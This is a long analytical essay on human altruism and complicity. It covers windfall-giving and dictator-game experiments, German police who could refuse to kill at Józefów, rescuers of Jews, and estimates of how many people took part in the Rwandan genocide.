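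Participants in richer and poorer countries spent similar amounts on others, although those in richer countries gave more to charity. The similarity is perhaps the study's most striking result, because $10,000 was more than a year's income for some participants, who needed the money much more themselves.

Dwyer and colleagues told half the recipients to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. They expected publicity to make people more generous, but found no significant difference. The public group did give more to charity, an average of $1,954 compared with $1,440, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. If publicity had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. With only 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But $1,440 is a large donation to make in private, so publicity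 can't be the main reason people gave.

### Dictator games and higher stakes

Most experiments on generosity involve much less money. In a dictator game, one person receives perhaps $10 or $20 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept whatever they get. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of many such experiments found that dictators gave away about 28% on average. Around 36% of them gave nothing, so those who gave anything must have given about 44% on average.

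Small changes to the rules can greatly reduce this generosity. In experiments in the 1990s, giving fell by about half when even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Dictators also give less when they can take money from the other player, according to Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 reanalysis of Engel's data, which appears in FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce studies. Some people may give in the standard game mainly because giving is the only thing the experimenter has invited them to do.

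Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, examined whether people become less generous when more money is involved. They asked students at a Jesuit university in Spain to decide what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. The students had to commit themselves before they learned the outcome, and the researchers carried out their decisions. Each student faced one of three prizes:

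| Prize | Average pledge | Share of prize | Students pledging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €2.40 | 48% | 21% |
| €100 | €26.19 | 26% | 35% |
| €1,000 | €219.88 | 22% | 18% |

Very generous pledges became rare as the prize grew. With €5 at stake, 37% of students pledged more than half, compared with 4% when the prize was €1,000, roughly a month's pay for a young Spanish worker. Only 2% pledged the whole €1,000. About 10% split the prize equally at every level. The average share pledged fell sharply between €5 and €100, but by only about 4 percentage points between €100 and €1,000.

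But a pledge of €220 may have felt much cheaper than a gift of €220. The researchers didn't tell the students their odds of winning, and a student who guessed her odds were one in fifty would expect the pledge to cost her only €4.40 on average. The researchers tested the €5 and €1,000 versions in classrooms but ran the €100 version online in the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown, so the €5 and €1,000 results are easier to compare. Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe earlier research on stakes as inconclusive, with results ranging from a sharp fall in giving to an increase.

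The British television show *Golden Balls* offered much larger sums. Its two finalists each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists playing for jackpots that averaged over $20,000 and reached about $175,000. Overall, 53% chose to split. The rate fell as jackpots rose from small to medium, then levelled off at around 45%.

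Splitting differs somewhat from giving, because a player who splits loses nothing by it if the other player steals. The finalists were also on television and had often just promised each other to split. Still, almost half of them gave up a chance to take a large jackpot from someone they had met that day. They were also influenced by how large the jackpot could have been, so the same sum could seem large in one episode and small in another.

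### Why household budgets look so much less generous

The recipients of the $10,000 gave about 17% of it to charity, and the Spanish students pledged 22% of their €1,000. The average American household gives about 1.4% of its spending to churches and charities.

The $6,400 figure is not comparable with household giving. If a mother spent part of her $10,000 on shoes for her son, that would count as benefiting someone else under the researchers' definition, but the same purchase would be recorded as clothing in a household budget. Comparing only charitable donations is fairer, and the gap is still more than tenfold.

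The participants in the $10,000 study were generous partly because they had not earned the money and had to spend it within three months. A worker who donates from her salary gives up savings she might need if she lost her job, while the participants gave up only other purchases. They had also just received a remarkable gift from strangers, which Dunn thinks was an important reason for their generosity.

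Experiments also make people think about giving. In a dictator game, the player's only decision is how much to give, and a lottery entrant has to write down a percentage for charity. At home, people can go for weeks without considering a donation, and nobody records this. Participants know that researchers will see their choices, or at least their reports of them. Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to spend the money, or say they had spent it, in socially desirable ways.

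The participants were unusual too. People who follow TED and volunteer for a mysterious experiment may be more generous than other people, and so may students at a Jesuit university, most of whom chose a Jesuit charity when they had a choice. *Altruism and the Link to Pro-social Pandemic Behavior* describes a survey in several European countries that asked people how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. The average answer was 11.7%, about half the Spanish students' figure, and the median was 5%. Almost a third said they would give nothing, even though the money was imaginary.

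The same people could easily produce both sets of results, because windfalls are rare. Suppose a household has an income of $100,000, including a $1,000 windfall, and gives away 20% of the windfall and 0.9% of the rest. Its donations come to $1,091, or about 1.1% of its income, almost exactly what the average American household gives.

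## Holocaust policemen who could refuse and civilians who hid Jews

On 13 July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit, had orders to kill about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. The major in command offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, a choice that no researcher could ethically give participants. Prosecutors in Hamburg questioned 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. The historian Christopher Browning used the prosecutors' records in *One Day in Jozefow* to reconstruct what the men did.

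The battalion had about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg. The rank and file were reservists with an average age of 39, whom the army considered too old for the front. More than 60% were working class, many of them dock workers and truck drivers, and most of the others were salesmen or clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. The men had all grown up before the Nazis took power, in a city where the party was weaker than in most of Germany, and few had been in combat.

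### The offer at Józefów

Major Wilhelm Trapp told his officers a day in advance that they were to send the young Jewish men to a work camp and shoot the women, children and old people. One lieutenant, who owned a timber business, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and Trapp's adjutant assigned him to escort the young men instead.

Most of the men learned their task at dawn from Trapp, who had tears in his eyes. He said he disliked the orders but they came from above, and he reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

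After a pause, one man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men stepped forward. They handed in their rifles and waited for other work.

The rest first cleared the Jewish quarter. They shot people who were too ill to walk, but most avoided shooting infants, despite orders to do so. In the forest, each man in the first firing squads walked beside the person he was about to kill, made them lie face down, and shot them in the neck at point-blank range. The killing went on until dusk.

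More men dropped out during the day. Several asked their captain for a different job and he refused, but a sergeant gave others guard duty. Some loitered by the trucks and tried to look busy. One man stopped after shooting an old woman. Another asked to leave after learning that the mother he had been given to shoot was a German from Kassel. A third deliberately missed on his fourth turn and ran into the woods to vomit. But when a sergeant repeated Trapp's offer to his own men before they joined the shooting, nobody accepted.

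The men who stepped out at the start made up 2 to 3% of the battalion. In *Ordinary Men*, his 1992 book about it, Browning estimates that perhaps 10%, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers, which would be roughly 50 to 100 men. Evidently, many who could not refuse in front of the whole battalion did so later, by speaking privately to a sergeant or hiding behind a truck. However, the estimate is loose, and some of the men who dropped out had already killed people.

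Over the following months the battalion shot Jews in other towns, hunted down those hiding in the forests, and forced many more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. By November 1943 it had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 people and deporting at least 45,000. The Security Police carried out about 30,000 of these shootings at the Majdanek and Poniatowa camps while the battalion stood guard.

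Józefów is so informative because nearly all the men could have refused and knew it, yet 80 to 90% took part. Browning knew of no other commander who invited his men to abstain so openly, but permission to abstain was more common. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), a collection of symposium speeches, the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen counts at least nine police battalions whose men had been told they did not have to kill.

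The episode was still an imperfect experiment. Trapp addressed his offer to the older men, so some of the younger ones may have thought it did not apply to them. The men had only moments to decide, in front of everyone they served with. The refusals saved none of the victims, because enough men remained to shoot them all.

### What happened to men who refused

Men in the battalion who would not shoot suffered little for it. The timber merchant told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to. Trapp protected him, and within months the merchant was back in Hamburg, where he was later promoted. Another man got extra guard duty, other unpleasant jobs and no promotion. Officers mostly left such men out of the firing squads, but one vengeful officer put a man on a squad because the man had not yet shot anybody.

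Refusal was not always permanent. Once, when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police gave the orders, even the timber merchant led his men to a killing site.

In *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), the historian David Kitterman looked for refusals across the German forces. He found 85 cases in the files of West German war-crimes investigators in which people refused to take part in killing civilians or prisoners of war. He found no proof that any of them died for refusing. Some cases appear in more than one row below.

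| Consequence | Cases |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Reprimand or unfulfilled threat | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| A lesser task, such as digging the pit or guarding the site | 4 |
| Combat duty as a punishment | 3 |
| Resignation or removal from post | 3 |
| Break-up of the officer's unit | 2 |
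| Concentration camp | 1 |

The man in the concentration camp was Nikolaus Hornig, a lawyer and police officer. In November 1941 his commander ordered him to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners. Hornig refused and told his men that shooting defenceless people was a crime. None of them joined in the shooting, although the unit sealed off the area. An SS court convicted him of undermining the troops' fighting spirit, and he spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald, where he kept his rank and pay. Kitterman concludes that his offence was teaching others that they could refuse.

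The regime could excuse individuals because it could replace them. A police commander named Bernhard Griese travelled to Königsberg to get a written order excusing his battalion from a planned execution of 365 Jews. While he was away, the Nazi security service shot them itself. In July 1942, Albert Battel, an army officer, helped close the bridges at Przemyśl to the SS, forced his way into the ghetto and moved 80 to 100 Jews to the army's headquarters. He received a reprimand and a transfer to the front, but the army eventually had to hand the people he had protected over to the SS.

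Kitterman's cases are not a random sample. Of the 85 men, 57 were officers, who could cite regulations or appeal to a friendly superior more easily than a private could. A man whose commander shot him on the spot might also have left no file. But defendants had a strong motive to find such cases, and Browning notes that in hundreds of trials over 45 years, no defendant or defense lawyer could document any severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

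Some killers may sincerely have believed that they would be killed for refusing. That is hard to believe of the men in Major Trapp's battalion after the first man opted out and Trapp took his side.

### Why did they do it?

Browning thinks conformity was the most important reason. The battalion had to carry out the shooting, so a man who refused left the work to his comrades. They were also his only company in a hostile country. Most who refused said they were too weak to kill, and few said killing was wrong. This spared the others a moral reproach but reinforced the idea that a tough man should be able to kill.

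Careers also mattered. Two men who abstained said they had businesses or trades to return to and did not need promotion in the police. Browning gives deference to authority a smaller role than might be expected, because the men's commander, unlike the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments on obedience, wept and offered to excuse them.

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Goldhagen argued instead that the men killed because they thought it was right. In his view, the belief that Jews were powerful, evil and had to be eliminated had become common sense in Germany well before Hitler, and the Nazi state only had to put it to use. On this account, peer pressure had little reluctance to overcome. In *Understanding Genocides*, Goldhagen (2009) uses the case of Martin Mundschütz to illustrate that a man squeamish about blood could still approve of the killing. Mundschütz,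 who broke down after weeks of shootings, begged his SS commander for a transfer. He got one and kept trying to join the SS.

The best evidence for Goldhagen's view is the killers' zeal. One policeman from Battalion 101 testified that there were always enough volunteers for the firing squads, and that at Józefów some had to be left behind. Other policemen ordered souvenir photographs. In the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered guards marching women prisoners away from the Helmbrechts camp to stop killing Jews. The guards went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners who had set out with them. Neither obedience nor general brutality explains that difference.

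Browning's best evidence against Goldhagen's account concerns 14 young men from Luxembourg who served in Battalion 101 and had not grown up in German culture. A German witness recalled that the Luxembourgers in his company took part in every action after Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers later wrote memoirs that described every small act of disobedience they could think of, but neither claimed to have refused to kill Jews, or mentioned Jews at all. This evidence is partly an argument from silence and covers only 14 men, but it suggests that men without a German upbringing behaved much as the Germans did.

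The battalion also killed people who were not Jewish. In January 1943, some of its men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles, mostly women. Partway through the operation they learned that the policeman was only wounded, but they carried on and then returned to the cinema.

Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He recalled that 3 of the 13 policemen consistently stayed away from operations against Jews and that nobody seemed to bother them. Some of the others were enthusiastic killers, but he had the impression that the policemen regarded killing Jews as dirty, unlike fighting partisans. Goldhagen had complained that Browning's estimate of 10 to 20% had no evidence behind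 it. Rufeisen's 23% gives it some support, though from a tiny group.

### Suspects as witnesses

Much of the disagreement is about whether to believe the policemen. Goldhagen excluded any uncorroborated testimony that made the speaker look better, on the grounds that nobody would write a history of crime from what criminals told the police. But this rule also removes most of the evidence of reluctance, which biases the result towards willing killers. Browning was willing to accept some of this testimony if it was vivid and resembled what others described. His example is the man who vomited in the woods. In his first interview the man claimed to remember only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited, told the story, and said he wanted to unburden his conscience.

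The men were speaking more than twenty years after the event, to prosecutors who might charge them. When others described Trapp's offer, many said they had not heard that part of the speech or could not remember it. The interrogators barely asked about antisemitism, and the men hardly mentioned it. The men also had a legal reason to keep quiet about it, since West German courts could treat racial hatred as one of the base motives that made a killing murder. Their silence is therefore very weak evidence of how much they hated Jews. Their testimony is better evidence of what happened than of why, particularly where several men described the same event.

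### How later historians judge the dispute

The Holocaust Chronicle records that many specialists thought Goldhagen's findings were either less original than he claimed or badly wrong. Browning, who was not a neutral judge, wrote in 2013 that later research had mostly confirmed and extended the earlier findings. Both men showed that ordinary Germans killed without coercion, which no serious scholar now disputes.

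*Neuere Täterforschung*, the historian Frank Bajohr's 2013 survey of research on the perpetrators, gives weight to both explanations. Bajohr agrees that comradeship kept the number of men who broke ranks very low and that killing quickly became easier with practice. But he reports that ideological training, though it did not trigger the murders, was a necessary condition for them. No generation or social class was immune. The sociologist Stefan Kühl puts more emphasis on the organisation. According to his publisher, Suhrkamp, he argues that membership in the institutions of the Nazi state led these men to do things they would have found inconceivable outside them.

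A mixed explanation fits the evidence best. Antisemitism largely explains why Jews were the victims and why some guards kept killing them against orders, but it explains much less well why men who were sickened by the shooting carried on. Browning himself accepts that prejudice played a part. He thinks years of propaganda made it easier for the men to conform, because they had come to see Jews as outside the community to which they had obligations.

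The dispute also affects how far the case generalises. If Browning is right, most groups of men could do the same under similar pressure. Goldhagen's account gives more reason for hope about people in general, and he credits postwar Germany with remaking itself through education. But he thinks the killers in Rwanda and Cambodia believed in what they were doing, so even on his view many societies can teach people to want a massacre.

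### People who hid Jews

A policeman at Józefów could avoid killing by stepping forward, but rescuing someone usually required much more. In occupied Poland the Germans made sheltering a Jew punishable by death, and they sometimes killed the whole household. In March 1944, German police in the village of Markowa shot Józef and Wiktoria Ulma, their six children and the eight Jews they were hiding. Penalties in Western Europe were usually lighter, often prison or a camp. Hosts everywhere had to find extra food under rationing and keep the secret from their neighbours, sometimes for years.

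Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, honours non-Jewish rescuers as Righteous Among the Nations. Echoes & Reflections' *Yad Vashem Criteria for Righteous Among Nations 2026* (2026) lists the requirements. Rescuers must have taken an active part in trying to save a Jew, knowingly risked their lives, and not made payment a condition of helping. The attempt need not have succeeded, but there must be archival evidence or testimony from the person they helped.

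Yad Vashem had recognised 28,707 people by January 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Righteous Among the Nations*. Jewish Virtual Library gives a figure of 28,217 for two years earlier, so the list was still growing by about 245 names a year.

The true number of rescuers is certainly higher. Yad Vashem's *Names and Numbers of Righteous Among the Nations* (2022) explains that most cases begin with a request from a survivor. Some survivors found the past too painful to revisit, some died before applying, and many in communist Eastern Europe did not know about the programme or could not apply. When a rescue failed, there was seldom a survivor to apply. Between 5,000 and 7,000 Jews went into hiding in Berlin, for example, and only about a quarter survived. Members of the Danish resistance, who helped most of Denmark's Jews escape to Sweden by boat, asked Yad Vashem not to honour them individually.

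The criteria also leave out people who would only help for money. Their motives were not altruistic, but they still saved lives.

### What set rescuers apart

The sociologist Samuel Oliner survived the Holocaust as a boy with the help of a Polish woman. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he, the education scholar Pearl Oliner and their colleagues interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews and 126 who had lived in the same countries but had not. The two groups were about equally religious. Rescuers more often described close families, parents who disciplined them more by reasoning than by hitting, and an upbringing that taught them to apply moral rules to everyone. The Oliners called this outlook "extensivity", a tendency to form attachments and to feel responsible for people outside one's own group.

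The Oliners classified 52% of the rescuers as acting mainly on the norms of a community they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network. Another 37% responded chiefly to a person in distress, and 11% acted mainly from abstract principle. Group loyalty, which kept policemen in the firing squads, therefore also led many people to hide Jews.

These interviews have their own biases. People were describing their parents about forty years later, and the rescuers knew by then that others admired what they had done. The rescuers may have come to remember their childhoods in ways that explained why they hid Jews.

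Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000) and found that circumstances also mattered a great deal. About two-thirds of the rescuers had first helped because somebody asked them to. Of everyone in the data who was asked, 96% agreed.

The Oliners deliberately sought out rescuers, who made up a far larger share of the sample than of the population, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of Europeans would have hidden a Jew if asked. Suppose a region has 10,000 adults. Fugitives ask 1,000 of them for help and 100 agree, a rate of 10%. Another 50 people help without being asked. If a researcher interviews all 150 rescuers and a random 50 of the 9,850 others, about 5 of those 50 will have turned somebody away. The researcher will find that 100 of the 105 interviewees who were asked for help agreed, or 95%.

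The comparison between people who were asked for help and people who weren't is more reliable. In the same example, a request raises the chance of helping from about 0.6% to 10%, and the researcher's sample would still show a very strong association between being asked and helping. Some of the association in the real data must exist because fugitives had good reason to ask people they trusted. Even so, many people who would have helped probably never faced the choice.

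To study where help was available, the political scientist Robert Braun mapped where 93% of Dutch Jews lived and compared their chances of evading deportation with their distance from different churches. *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016) reports that Jews were more likely to evade deportation if they lived near a minority church, meaning a Catholic church in a mainly Protestant area or a Protestant church in a Catholic one. The pattern held within municipalities, so it was not only a result of some towns being more tolerant.

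Whichever faith was the local minority was better at rescue. Braun argues that members of a minority can more easily identify with another threatened group. They also tend to form close, separate networks, where secrets are easier to keep. Someone who wanted to help but had no such network would have struggled to find a second hiding place when the first became unsafe.

### How many killed and how many helped

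Bajohr estimates that 200,000 to 250,000 Germans and Austrians were perpetrators of the Holocaust. Goldhagen suggests there may have been half a million perpetrators, counting anyone who knowingly contributed to the killing in some tangible way, such as a guard or an official who passed on orders. The table compares these figures with some counts of rescuers. Its population figures are approximate.

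| Group | Number | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| German and Austrian perpetrators (Bajohr) | 200,000–250,000 | 0.3% of 80 million |
| German and Austrian perpetrators (Goldhagen) | 500,000 | 0.6% of 80 million |
| Righteous, Netherlands | 5,982 | 0.07% of 9 million |
| Righteous, Lithuania | 924 | 0.03% of 2.8 million |
| Righteous, Belgium | 1,787 | 0.02% of 8.3 million |

The number of recognised rescuers per person is a poor guide to how safe a country was for Jews. The Netherlands has about three times Belgium's rate, but about three-quarters of Dutch Jews died, compared with less than half of those in Belgium. Lithuania also has a higher rate than Belgium, and nearly all of its Jews died. German control, the speed of the killing and the chance of escape differed too much from place to place for the rescuer rate to show how safe Jews were.

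Many more people count as helpers under a broader definition of help. In *Secret City* (2002), the historian Gunnar Paulsson estimated that about 28,000 Jews hid in Warsaw outside the ghetto, and that 70,000 to 90,000 people, or 7 to 9% of the city's non-Jewish population, helped them in some way. He put the number of blackmailers and others who preyed on those in hiding at 3,000 to 4,000, or less than 0.5%. He inferred these figures from incomplete records, and some of the helpers took payment or did only a small favour. If the figures are roughly right, helpers outnumbered predators by about twenty to one. Fugitives were still in danger, because they might need several helpers to stay alive and a single blackmailer could betray a whole household.

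More than nine in ten people in Warsaw did neither. No one can say how many of them refused a request, how many were too frightened to offer, and how many did not care. Tel Aviv University's *Holocaust Memory Today* (2026) warns that museums and exhibitions now give rescuers so much attention that visitors may forget how exceptional they were.

In Germany, there was no sharp line between doing nothing and taking part. Browning describes Mary Fulbrook's study of Udo Klausa, the chief civilian administrator of a county near Auschwitz. Klausa shot nobody and regarded his work as "only administration", but he carried out the policies that impoverished the county's Jews and prepared the way for their deportation. He seems to have had something like a nervous breakdown when the mass deportations began in 1942, but he remained loyal to the regime until the end of the war.

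A share of 0.3 or 0.6% mostly reflects how many people the regime needed, although it makes mass killing look like the work of a tiny, abnormal minority. Goldhagen notes that Nazi leaders staffed the killing units casually, often with whoever was available, and they seem never to have worried about finding enough willing men. When they sent 500 middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, at least 400 took part in the killing.

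## How many people took part in the Rwandan genocide

Most of the people who took part in the Rwandan genocide were civilians, and many lived within walking distance of their victims. The country's Hutu majority had governed since independence in 1962. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army of mainly Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a power-sharing agreement in August 1993, but on 6 April 1994 unidentified attackers shot down the Hutu president's plane. Hutu extremists seized the government and used soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers to try to exterminate the Tutsi minority. They also killed Hutu opponents. The genocide ended in July, when the RPF won the war.

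The political scientist Omar McDoom estimates in *Contested Counting* (2020) that 491,000 to 522,000 Tutsi died, nearly two-thirds of those in the country. In *How Many Died in Rwanda?* (2020), Verpoorten estimates 562,000 to 662,000. Both start with about 800,000 Tutsi before the genocide, so they differ mainly over how many survived. A Rwandan government census counted 1,074,017 dead, about 94% of them Tutsi. McDoom rejects that figure because, added to the government's count of 309,000 survivors, it would make the Tutsi 17.8% of the population in 1994, slightly more than their share before hundreds of thousands of people, mainly Tutsi, fled around independence.

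### Straus's estimate

Some Rwandan officials have spoken of three million perpetrators, which is more than the 2.58 million Hutu aged 18 to 54 in the 1991 census. Numbers like this come from assuming two or three attackers for every victim. If there were 500,000 victims and each perpetrator killed ten, there were only 50,000 perpetrators. The political scientist Scott Straus tried to find a better method in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (2004). He defined a perpetrator as anyone who took part in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, whether or not that person struck a blow, and excluded people who only looted.

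In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, most chosen at random from lists of people who had confessed and been sentenced. He expected them to be less truthful about their motives and how many people they had killed than about the size of their group. So he asked how many people had joined the attack and how many cells (the smallest administrative units) they came from, and divided the first number by the second. Among the 166 prisoners who could answer both questions, the average was 22 attackers per cell. The average attack involved 116 people, and only one prisoner said he had acted alone.

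Straus then scaled this up to the whole country:

1. Rwanda had 145 communes. He excluded 12 where he judged that no genocide had occurred, mostly because the RPF controlled them. The other 133, with about 44 cells each, had 5,852 cells.
2. At 22 attackers per cell, that makes 128,744 people.
3. Attacks on different days involved different people, so he raised the average to 30 to 35 per cell, or 175,560 to 204,820 people.
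4. He added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen.
5. He used a lower figure for 11 communes that had few Tutsi or that the RPF captured early, which removed 7,260 people.

The result is 178,300 to 207,560 perpetrators, which he widened to 175,000 to 210,000. That is 14 to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54, 7 to 8% of all Hutu in that age group, and about 3% of all Hutu, including children. The last figure is roughly ten times Bajohr's estimate of the share of Germans and Austrians who were perpetrators of the Holocaust.

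The third step is the weakest. Straus writes that he knew of no systematic way to work out how much the groups changed from day to day, so he used his own judgement to raise the figure from 22 to between 30 and 35. That increase accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the final total. The method also assumes that recruitment worked in much the same way everywhere, but his regional averages, each based on only a few interviews, ranged from 10 attackers per cell in Gikongoro to 38 in Butare.

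The number of cells is also uncertain. Straus used a list from 1975, the last he could find, while McDoom reports more than 9,000 cells in 1994. With 9,000 cells and the same number of attackers in each, Straus's method would give an estimate of roughly 250,000 to 290,000 perpetrators. The true correction would be smaller because some prisoners described their attacks by sector, a larger unit. If each sector contained more cells, those attacks would imply fewer attackers per cell.

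Straus used the prison population as a rough check. About 110,000 people were in prison on genocide charges, and courts were acquitting 19% of those they tried, which suggests that about 89,000 of the prisoners were guilty. He guessed that about as many other perpetrators were dead, abroad or at large.

### The community courts

Between 2002 and 2012 Rwanda tried most genocide suspects in *gacaca* courts, where elected local people judged their neighbours. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched the records of about 1.6 million trials to work out how many separate people the courts had found guilty.

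The table compares their results with Straus's. All the shares use his population base from the 1991 census. For the court figures, the shares of men also assume that 95% of violent offenders and 88% of all offenders were men, based on percentages in Grabmeier (2022), *Research shows middle-aged men led the violence in 1994 genocide in Rwanda*.

| Group | People | Share of Hutu aged 18–54 | Share of Hutu men aged 18–54 |
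|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators (Straus) | 175,000–210,000 | 7–8% | 14–17% |
| Guilty of violence (courts) | 229,069–234,155 | 9% | 17–18% |
| Guilty of any offence (courts) | 847,233–888,307 | 33–34% | 59–62% |

These shares are somewhat too high because the population had grown by about 8% since the census, and some offenders were teenagers, over 54 or not Hutu. Adjusting for population growth alone lowers the last figure to 55–57% of men. Still, the two estimates of violent participation are close, even though one came from prisoners' memories and the other from verdicts.

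### Higher counts and doubtful verdicts

Other scholars have arrived at much larger numbers. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses records of prosecutions for violence, which cover 77,000 people in the category for organised groups such as militias and 432,000 in the category for individual violence. The total is more than twice the number of people found guilty in the count by Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues. Acquittals can explain only a little of the difference, since 86% of trials ended in a guilty verdict (Truthout, *Rwanda how to deal with a million genocide suspects*). Double counting probably explains more, since many defendants faced several trials.

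Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues also cite McDoom's estimate of 423,000 participants, which would be a third of the men in Straus's base. But in his summary of *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* (2020), McDoom writes that one in five Hutu men committed violence, and in an interview for LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* he put it at one in four. These shares are probably lower because he counts men outside Straus's age range.

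The courts may have convicted some innocent people and acquitted some guilty ones. McDoom warns in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (2013) that people intimidated witnesses and co-opted judges, and that some defendants may have confessed falsely to get shorter sentences. In Human Rights Watch's *Justice Compromised* (2011), survivors complain that some perpetrators escaped arrest, and convicts complain that officials and private individuals manipulated their trials. The courts usually ordered looters to compensate victims or their families, which gave people a financial reason to make accusations.

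Record-keeping was also sometimes poor. McDoom had collected handwritten lists of Tutsi residents and victims from 20 communities before the gacaca authorities compiled their national data. Compared with these lists, the national figures understated the number of survivors in ten communities by an average of 20% and overstated it in the other ten by an average of 49%. This comparison tested the survivor counts, not the verdicts, but it is a good reason to treat any gacaca figure as approximate.

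### How concentrated the killing was

The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. He used this figure to illustrate how unequal the killing might have been if there were 200,000 perpetrators, made up of 180,000 ordinary civilians and 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers. At an average of 0.7 each, the civilians would have killed 126,000 people, about 25% of 500,000 victims. The other 10% of perpetrators would have killed the remaining 75%, or nearly 19 people each.

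This result depends heavily on the prisoners' honesty. If they had killed an average of 1.4 people each, ordinary civilians would have committed half of the killings. The zealous killers can't all have been men with automatic weapons. A government study, which Straus could not verify, attributed only 15% of deaths to firearms, 38% to machetes and 17% to clubs.

The court records show much less concentration. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that 11% of violent offenders accounted for 25% of violent crimes. But they counted crimes, and one crime might be a single assault or an attack that killed hundreds. The courts also had poor access to the worst killers, many of whom fled or died. The political scientist Cyanne Loyle told Science News that researchers who studied ordinary villagers had "mistaken a sideshow for the main event". She cited a school near Murambi, where militias with machine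 guns and explosives killed more than 40,000 people in three days.

Loyle is probably right about who did most of the killing, but the villagers' role also mattered. They searched houses and fields for people who had escaped the large massacres, so a family hiding in a marsh had to avoid every villager who was searching.

### Why people joined

The perpetrators' median age was 34, and most men of that age were married, so they were not mainly unattached young men. In his later book, *The Order of Genocide*, Straus attributes the violence more to the combination of civil war, a powerful state and a system of ethnic classification than to widespread ethnic hatred. In a review of the book, Shaw (2007) reports that the president's assassination and fear of the RPF strongly motivated local instigators, but that most participants were more afraid of what other Hutu would do to them if they stayed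 out.

Perpetrators have a reason to say they were afraid, and Straus himself lists motives among the answers they were most likely to distort. McDoom's study of Tare, a rural community in the south-west, depends less on what perpetrators said about themselves. He mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents and found that the courts or fellow suspects had implicated 24% of adult Hutu men in killing. A man's odds of being a convicted perpetrator rose by 4% for each percentage point increase in the share of convicted perpetrators among his neighbours within 100 metres, and by 21 to 25% for each percentage point increase among the other members of his household.

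Living near a local organiser had a weaker and less certain effect. Living near Tutsi made no detectable difference, even though relations had been good before the genocide and more than a third of Tare's Tutsi were in mixed marriages.

McDoom thinks neighbours and relatives drew each other in. The pattern has other possible causes, since recruiters went from house to house and witnesses may have been readier to accuse a known killer's brother. But he also found that killers had much larger social networks than other men, so the ties that usually help a community look after its members seem to have helped organisers recruit killers.

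Many accounts of the genocide blame the radio station RTLM, which urged Hutu to kill Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive it with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, or about 10% of participants. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, concludes that the station's effect was real but marginal. Fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, and violence began early in some places that the station probably did not reach. A re-analysis published by FIRE, an American free-speech group, found that adding radio reception to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of violence, though a small real effect would produce the same result. Even on the highest of these estimates, about nine in ten participants would have joined without RTLM.

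Greed is easier to document. Nearly three-quarters of the people the courts convicted had committed only property crimes, usually looting victims and their homes. Some of the killers also wanted property, and McDoom notes that men who lived close to others heard about more opportunities to loot and to attack.

### Hutu who refused or sheltered Tutsi

Refusing to take part was dangerous in Rwanda, whereas German policemen who declined to shoot Jews had little to fear. Straus and Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues both note that attackers killed Hutu who refused, and Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues add that many died trying to save Tutsi. According to LSE's *The Psychology of Security*, accusations of disloyalty multiplied as the RPF advanced, and extremists treated the accused as enemy collaborators.

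No one knows how often refusing led to death. McDoom describes a survey by the economist Philip Verwimp that covered 1,620 Hutu in three prefectures. Forty-three had died violently, nine of them killed by Hutu militia. Since most Hutu men did not join the attacks, refusing or keeping away can't usually have been fatal, but a man with a crowd at his door had no way to know what would happen if he refused.

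Félicité Niyitegeka, a Hutu laywoman who ran a church centre in Gisenyi, sheltered Tutsi there and helped others cross the border. Her brother, an army colonel, urged her to leave, but she refused to abandon the people in her care, and militiamen killed her with them. There is no reliable national count of people who hid Tutsi, partly because some of them died and some hid one person while joining attacks on others.

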